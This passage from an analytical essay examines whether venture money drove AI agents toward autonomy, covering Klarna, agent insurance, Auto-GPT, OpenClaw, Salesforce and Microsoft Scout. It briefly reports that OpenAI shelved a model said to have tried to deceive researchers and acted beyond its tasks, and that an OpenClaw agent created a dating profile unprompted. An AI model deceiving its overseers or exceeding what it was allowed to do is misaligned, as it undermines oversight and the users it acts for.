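Many employers cut staff too soon. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* ("More than half of the bosses who rushed into AI layoffs regret them", 2026) reports a survey by Careerminds, a career-transition company, of 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs during the previous year. More than three quarters said their company had cut jobs because of AI or similar technology. Only 8.4% said the restructuring had fully met expectations and that they would do it the same way again, while 54.6% said it had not been worthwhile because AI needed more human supervision than expected. More than half of the companies began rehiring within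 six months.

The survey left out companies that adopted AI without laying anyone off, so it can't show how common the mistake was. It also doesn't show that competition caused the mistake, since an employer may cut jobs early simply to save money. Huxiu's account of Syndio, which sells software for pay decisions, comes closer to an admission of haste. Syndio laid off staff in May 2026 to make itself leaner for the AI era, then lost other employees it wanted to keep. By August it had rehired an economist it had dismissed, and its chief executive later wrote that the pursuit of efficiency had a downside.

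### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, which lets shoppers buy now and pay later, had a strong reason to cut costs. It began 2023 with steep losses, and its valuation had fallen from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion, according to The Independent. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted the company to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig". Fortune (2024) noted that Klarna was reportedly considering a stock market listing when it announced its assistant's results in February 2024, so the announcement was also aimed at future shareholders.

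In its first month, the assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, or 2.3 million conversations in 23 markets, according to the announcement, which FF News published as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and got their problems solved in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

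The figure of 700 was an estimate of the work done, not a count of people dismissed. By that estimate, the work was also light, since 700 people each working 160 hours in a month would have less than three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations. Human agents may handle several chats at once, but many of these conversations were probably simple, and the harder ones would still have needed people.

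In 2024, Klarna stopped hiring and planned to shrink from 5,000 employees to 2,000 by not replacing people who left, according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. Fortune reported in December that Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had used an AI-generated version of himself to present the company's results, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

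According to Gizmodo, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, and Klarna began testing remote human agents in what he called "an Uber type of setup". *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) notes that Siemiatkowski denied turning away from AI.

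The details partly support that denial. The Independent reports that Klarna meant the remote workers to replace the few thousand human agents it already employed through outside companies. The plan therefore changed who did the human share of the work. Klarna also kept the assistant. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 human agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

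That saving must be relative to what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, because Klarna's actual costs rose. Klarna reported spending $53 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up 20% from $44 million a year earlier. The value of purchases through Klarna also grew 20% over 2025, so service costs seem to have grown about as fast as the business.

In February 2026, Klarna said it had 49% fewer employees than in late 2022 and 104% more revenue. The employee count presumably excludes customer service workers employed by outside companies, so it doesn't show how many people still answer Klarna's customers.

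News reports, including IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026), still cite Klarna as a company that had to bring people back. But the company has kept expanding its use of AI. On November 17, 2026, it opened a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of early users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. This launch was more cautious than the one in 2024, perhaps because of what happened then, or because an agent that shops for people can do more damage than one that answers questions.

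Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company relied on AI too heavily too early, but he blamed cost-cutting, not pressure to launch before a rival. The mistake doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Klarna listed its shares at $40 each in September 2025, four months after Siemiatkowski's admission. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* states that the company raised $169 million, while existing shareholders sold more than 29 million shares, worth about $1.17 billion before fees. PYMNTS's *Klarna Tests Agentic Commerce as Card Volume Jumps 111%* (2026) reports that customers spent $4.5 billion on Klarna's card in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Any customers lost to poor service were too few to stop that growth.

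### When customers impose the penalty

Klarna's shoppers come mainly for credit, so they may put up with a bad customer service chat. Customers who buy an agent to do a job have more reason to leave if it does the job badly. Former employees of 11x said that most of its customers left. If Gartner is right that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects, many other vendors will lose business too.

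Buyers can react quickly when the failure is obvious. Huxiu reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI customer-service system, but calls to its human staff rose instead of falling, and the bank reversed the cuts. The bank bore the cost of that mistake, whereas a vendor loses money only if the buyer cancels, demands a refund or warns others.

Bad reviews may not matter much if customers and investors expect the agent to improve. Cognition's valuation kept rising after Answer.AI's discouraging trial of Devin, and better models later made the agent much more useful. Other founders could reasonably conclude that launching an unreliable agent is worth the risk.

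### What insurers do with agent risk

Insurance can turn a possible future loss into an immediate cost. If launching an unreliable agent carries a 20% chance of a loss of 10, an insurer that covers the loss has to charge at least 2 to break even. The vendor would then do better to wait, even if it could never have paid the 10 itself. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and someone makes the vendor buy the policy.

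Insurers can't yet estimate losses from agents well, because they have few past claims to learn from. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) draws on interviews with analysts and eight executives. Most cyber policies are written for losses from a security event, such as a hacker breaking in. But a company might give an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. The company would then have a loss without a conventional hacker, and possibly without any initial unauthorized access.

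Cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing policies applied to AI rather than excluding it. Some were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. That exclusion would matter a great deal to companies that let agents work alone.

Exclusions have advanced further in general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that let insurers exclude such harm when it arises from generative AI. A lawyer who works on insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses. They would do little to limit the use of a bookkeeping agent, because its mistakes cost money but rarely injure anyone.

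Professional liability insurance is more relevant to autopilots because it covers costly mistakes in professional work. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading in this insurance too. Many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

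When an insurance policy excludes AI losses, the policyholder bears them, and the policyholder may be the vendor's customer. A customer that knows this can demand a better guarantee or refuse to buy. But many companies have lost coverage for AI without realizing it, according to Erin Kenneally, whom Hinton (2026) interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits from concern about the problem. If Kenneally is right, many exclusions put no pressure on the vendor, because the customer doesn't know it carries the risk.

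Some insurers have begun to sell coverage specifically for agents. Cowbell introduced a separate policy for small and medium-sized companies in November 2026 (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). The startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million*, 2026). Harbor would have a financial reason to insist on effective controls, because it would pay when they failed.

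Insurance has also begun to affect how startups sell. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, a coding-agent startup, sought to satisfy corporate purchasing departments by obtaining a certification in August 2026 that comes with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's of London. Large customers can therefore make a startup prove something about its agent before they buy it. But all of these products appeared in the second half of 2026, so they can't have restrained the startups that launched unreliable agents in 2024 and 2025.

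### OpenAI holds back a model

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Gangwar describes reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

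GPT-6.1 Astra was also supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI therefore temporarily gave up the kind of improvement that companies selling autonomous agents most wanted. This is good evidence that competition doesn't force every developer to launch as soon as it can.

OpenAI waited only until November to release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). In the meantime it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old when the company canceled its successor. In the launch game, a waiting company's payoff falls from 3 to 1 if its rival launches alone, a far greater loss than OpenAI seems to have risked. A startup whose only product isn't ready has nothing to sell while it waits, and it may run out of money before the next version works.

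### Why the same penalty may not stop a startup

Suppose again that launching an unreliable agent carries a 20% chance of a loss of 10. A large company can pay the full loss, so its expected penalty is 2 and it waits. A startup can't lose more than it has. If it launches alone and gets 4, a failure wipes out only that 4, so its expected penalty is 0.8. It averages 3.2, more than the 3 it would get by waiting. If its rival launches too, it averages 1.6, still more than the 1 it would get by waiting. The startup therefore launches whether or not its rival does, even though its agent is the same as the large company's and just as likely to fail.

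The large company's caution also makes the market more attractive to the startup, which gets 4 before any penalty if it launches alone but only 2 if both launch. An investor might therefore prefer markets where established companies have good reason to be careful.

Companies' limited ability to pay has already constrained regulators. Air AI couldn't pay most of its FTC judgment, and the SEC didn't fine Presto after considering its finances. A large company with the same record would probably have paid much more.

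Losing customers can hurt a startup more than a large company, which has revenue from other products. But this threat affects a startup's launch only if customers would leave before its next funding round, and they may take longer than that to discover an agent's mistakes. A purchasing department's requirements for insurance or test results take effect sooner, because the startup has to meet them before making the sale. They are more likely to delay a launch than a fine or lawsuit that comes after the damage, at least if the startup needs large companies as customers.

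## Would agents have become this autonomous without venture money?

If investors' expectations caused the move to autonomy, agents made without venture money should have stayed closer to assistants. Open-source software, which anyone can use and change for free, is a good place to start looking, because its unpaid contributors have no fund to repay and don't treat workers' wages as a market to capture.

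### Auto-GPT and its 16-day-old model

On March 30, 2023, Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released a free program called Auto-GPT. It used OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out 16 days earlier. The user gave the agent a name, a role and a goal. GPT-4 then split the goal into smaller tasks, carried them out with tools such as a web browser, and used the results to decide what to do next.

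Richards announced Auto-GPT as an experiment to make GPT-4 into "a fully autonomous AI", in a post that DirectIndustry (2023) reproduces. Cognition used almost the same words to advertise Devin a year later. Auto-GPT could ask for permission before each step, but it also had a continuous mode that never asked. In that mode, a user could only watch or stop the program, which would put Auto-GPT at or near L5, the top of Feng and colleagues' scale.

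By April 12, more than 33,000 people had starred Auto-GPT on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, according to Know Your Meme. A star is a free bookmark, so it measures interest better than use. Early users found that Auto-GPT got stuck in loops, invented information and ran up GPT-4 charges. Many people evidently wanted to try a fully autonomous agent long before one worked well.

Richards also built Auto-GPT with a different aim from investors, who hoped to sell agents to employers. He wanted workers to have the agents. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* quotes a post in which he said Auto-GPT could save people from mass job loss because everyone would have their own team of agents.

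Auto-GPT is a rare example of a project that can be observed both before and after it took venture funding. A company formed around it in 2023, hired most of its maintainers, and raised a reported $12 million from investors including Redpoint, according to AI Engineer's *AutoGPT*.

The company's main product now gives its agents less freedom than the original program, which remains available as AutoGPT Classic. Users assemble an agent from blocks, such as a call to an AI model or a connection to another service, and can inspect each step. A dashboard lists actions that need attention. Users can also describe what they want and let the software assemble the agent, which can then run on a schedule with nobody present.

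Venture funding did not push AutoGPT toward a more autonomous agent, although the company still sells agents that run unattended. The most likely reason is reliability, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also laid out their agents' steps in advance. But investors may still have preferred more autonomous agents. About six months after AutoGPT raised $12 million, Founders Fund led a $175 million investment in Cognition, which was promising an autonomous engineer.

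### OpenClaw turns investors down

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, under another name. It runs on the user's computer, connects to a model such as Claude or GPT, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Fortune (2026) describes it as "always on", able to manage email and control a web browser without waiting for a prompt.

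OpenClaw passed 145,000 GitHub stars by early February 2026 and had 247,000 by March 2. Auto-GPT had about 186,900 in August 2026, after more than three years. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's blog, calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. OpenClaw has also announced that 4.5 million new "claws" appear every week, but it does not define a claw, and one person could create many.

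In February, Steinberger wrote on his personal site, steipete.me, that people were asking how they could invest in OpenClaw. He could see it becoming "a huge company", but he had already spent 13 years building a business and did not want to run another. He joined OpenAI instead and said OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would keep supporting the project, according to Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.

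The resulting foundation is a non-profit with paid staff. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is also a major donor. Microsoft contributes code, and Tencent pays full-time maintainers. The software company Red Hat announced its sponsorship in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). The foundation's first outside board member, David Morin, founded the venture firm Offline Ventures. None of these backers can sell shares in OpenClaw, and most of them arrived after the project had spread widely. Volunteers still do much of the work. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) counts 933 contributors to the August release, 569 of them new to the project.

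OpenClaw also gave users a highly autonomous agent with weak safeguards. One of its maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line. Version 2.0 was easier to install but still did not turn on the sandbox, an isolated space for running untrusted code, by default. One student, Jack Luo, set up an agent to explore what it could do and later discovered that, without being told to, it had created a dating profile and was screening possible matches. So enthusiasts, like founders rushing to their next funding round, release agents before they are safe, though enthusiasts often experiment on their own accounts and computers.

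Both projects depended indirectly on investors' money, because they relied on models that investors had paid to develop. Auto-GPT's users needed a paid OpenAI account. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index used GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Without the billions that investors put into AI labs, Richards and Steinberger might have had no model capable of running an agent. Investors may therefore have made agents possible, but this doesn't show that they pushed the makers of agents to remove human control.

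A larger limitation is that Auto-GPT and OpenClaw are tools that people run for themselves. OpenClaw's stated purpose is to serve human potential, "not in place of it". Neither project sold finished accounts to a business owner who would otherwise have hired an accountant. They are good evidence that highly autonomous agents would have existed without venture capital, but weaker evidence that autopilots would have.

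### Salesforce promises shareholders digital labor

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has been a public company since 2004 and doesn't need venture funding. It calls the agents its customers use "digital labor". On an earnings call in December 2025, its chief revenue officer, Miguel Milano, said customers would use Salesforce as a platform for digital labor in sales, service and marketing. He called the effect on what Salesforce could earn "exponential", according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*.

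Foundation Capital had made much the same argument in 2024, using Salesforce as its example. The similarity suggests that public shareholders, like venture funds, may value a company more highly if it can expand from software into labor. Public shareholders don't need to sell within ten years, but share prices depend on expected growth, and Salesforce's revenue was growing by only 9% a year.

The agents were still a small business. Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, had annual recurring revenue of about $540 million, up 330% in a year, according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That implies roughly $126 million a year earlier. MarTech reports that Salesforce expected total revenue of about $41.5 billion for the year, so Agentforce was about 1.3% of that. Customers had signed 18,500 Agentforce deals, but only 9,500 were paid. Milano was promising shareholders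 a future market, much as startups do.

Salesforce also had an existing business to defend. It charges for many of its products per employee, so agents that replace its customers' staff could reduce its revenue, whoever sells them. On the same earnings call, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, rejected the idea that AI would kill the software industry. Fear of losing customers could have led Salesforce to sell agents even if its shareholders had never thought about labor budgets.

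In April 2023, Clara Shih, then head of Salesforce's customer-service business, responded to Auto-GPT by advising companies to keep a human in the loop. Salesforce launched Agentforce in the autumn of 2024. By then, venture investors had published their case for selling labor, and Sierra, a venture-funded startup co-founded by former Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor, was selling customer-service agents. Salesforce's example shows that a company can sell digital labor without venture money. But Salesforce may have been responding to venture-funded startups, so its example doesn't show that it would have sold digital labor without them.

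### Microsoft moves from copilots to autopilots

OpenClaw had more influence on Microsoft's change of direction. In February 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the security risk of OpenClaw to a virus. By May, Microsoft was testing its own version internally, and in June it announced Scout, an agent for office workers that uses OpenClaw's technology. Microsoft (2026) says Scout can prepare for meetings, resolve scheduling conflicts and handle routine tasks "without asking".

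Scout is the first of the agents Microsoft calls Autopilots. They run all the time, use their own identity when acting for a user, and don't need a new prompt for each task, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Scout, New Enterprise Autopilot Built on OpenClaw, Announced at Build 2026* (2026). Nadella said building more of them was "the future of what we think of as the Copilot ecosystem", according to Cloud Wars.

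Microsoft uses the word differently from Bek. Scout works for the professional inside programs such as Outlook and Teams, so commercially it is still an assistant, even though it acts more independently. Its separate identity lets a company trace what it did, and administrators can set rules for it and monitor its work. Microsoft charges for much of its office software per employee, so it has good reason to make each employee's agent more autonomous but little reason to help customers do without those employees.

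Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) describes Microsoft's Scout as very similar to Gemini Spark, an agent that Google had already released to some American subscribers. Competition from a fast-growing free project and a large rival selling a similar product explains Microsoft's timing well. Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) notes that Microsoft did not give full details of the agent at launch. This is consistent with a company in a hurry, though companies often announce products early.

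### Assistants that raised venture money

Venture investors also paid generously for assistants. According to Bek, the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 were copilots. One of them was Cursor, the code editor that Answer.AI's team preferred to Devin. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in yearly revenue and that investors had valued it at $29.3 billion. Two months earlier, investors had valued Cognition, the maker of Devin, at $10.2 billion.

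A founder could reasonably have concluded that an assistant was the better way to raise money, but investors paid about $29 for each dollar of Anysphere's yearly revenue and up to $140 for each dollar of Cognition's. The Cognition figure leaves out Windsurf's revenue. Even if including it doubled Cognition's total, investors paid about $70 per dollar, more than twice what they paid for Anysphere. They may have been paying more for autonomy, or for growth, since Cognition was much smaller and its revenue had been rising extremely fast.

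Cursor itself became more autonomous. Sequoia Capital says that most of Cursor's users treated the AI as autocomplete in early 2025, but that a year later agents were starting more tasks than people were. Better models and growing trust are enough to explain this change, especially as Claude Code's users were choosing to approve fewer actions by hand over the same period. Cursor is still not an autopilot, because its customers are programmers who direct the agents and answer for the code.

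Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, may go further. Bek uses it as an example of a copilot, but later in the same essay writes that Harvey "is moving quickly to autopilot". Sequoia has invested in Harvey and would benefit if it reached the larger market, so the statement is better evidence of what an investor wants from the company than of what its product can do.

If Harvey sold finished contracts directly to businesses, it would compete with the law firms that pay for its software, so it has a reason not to. Bek sees this conflict as an opportunity for new startups, which have no professional customers to offend. Even if the companies that sell successful assistants refuse to change, investors can therefore push an industry toward autopilots by funding a competitor that sells to the professionals' clients.

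Two AI labs raised large sums by promising AI that collaborates with people rather than more autonomous agents. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025, and Humans& raised $480 million in January 2026. The venture firm a16z led the investment in Thinking Machines, a year after its partner Alex Rampell compared the software market with the much larger labor market.

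Investors who believe in replacing labor will evidently fund other ideas too. But the two labs are weak counterexamples, because neither had released a product when it raised the money, and investors were mainly backing well-known researchers. Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, released in October 2025, lets developers adapt existing AI models for their own purposes. A developer could use it to make either an assistant or a very autonomous agent, so the company's collaborative aims don't determine how much human control remains.

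### Which came first?

If investors' arguments caused the shift toward autonomy, those arguments should have appeared before the products. If better models caused it, the products should have appeared soon after agents could do the work. The dates don't fit either account perfectly.

| Date | Investors' argument | Agents and what they could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 comes out; Auto-GPT follows 16 days later |
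| By August 2023 | Tavel tells startups to sell work | |
| March 2024 | | Devin launches as "fully autonomous" and fixes 13.86% of test problems |
| April to August 2024 | Foundation Capital and Rampell describe labor as a market | |
| January 2025 | | Devin succeeds at 3 of Answer.AI's 20 tasks |
| October 2025 | | The best agent completes 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index |
| November 2025 | | Steinberger publishes the first version of OpenClaw |
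| March 2026 | Bek publishes a plan for autopilots | |
| June 2026 | | Microsoft announces Scout |
| November 2026 | | The best model completes 41.3% of Remote Labor Index projects |

GPT-4's release prompted an attempt to make it autonomous within weeks, before any of the investors' essays appeared, so the idea can't have come from them. But by August 2023 investors were recommending that startups sell finished work, long before agents could do most of that work reliably. Better models can explain why people started experimenting with autonomous agents in 2023, but not why startups were selling agents as workers in 2024.

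The argument in an essay may be older than the essay itself, because investors discuss ideas with founders privately before publishing them. Tavel was describing a startup that already sold finished legal documents. The allegations against Nate also suggest that investors wanted full automation before GPT-4.

Later events fit better with the explanation that improved models made agents more autonomous. Auto-GPT and OpenClaw both attracted huge interest, but OpenClaw had far more capable models to work with. Staufer and colleagues found that more than twice as many research papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Volunteers, researchers, Microsoft and venture-funded startups all turned to agents during the same few years, and better models are the one cause that clearly affected all of them.

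Richards and Cognition also made similar promises about their agents, but Richards gave Auto-GPT away as an experiment, while Cognition sold Devin as an engineer for $500 a month. Venture money is a more persuasive explanation for selling an unreliable agent as a worker than for building one.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured how venture funding affects the autonomy of a startup's product. The AI Agent Index can't fill this gap, because it covers only 30 products, most of them from large companies.

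A better study would follow startups that use the same models and sell to the same occupation, some with venture funding and some without. Suppose 20% of the products in each group began at L4 or above, and two years later 60% of the funded startups' products had reached that level, compared with 45% of the others. Better models and similar customers, which both groups would have had, could account for the 25-point rise in the unfunded group. The funded group's rise would be 15 points larger, which would be a rough estimate of the difference associated with venture money.

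Investors' influence on founders' plans might account for less than 15 points of that, because investors may have picked founders who already intended to build autonomous products. Comparing startups that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it could reduce this problem. However, investors' choice of founders is also part of venture capital's influence on the industry as a whole.

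The unfunded startups would also be an imperfect comparison, because they might promise more autonomy in response to their funded rivals. That would narrow the gap between the groups and make venture money look less important than it was.
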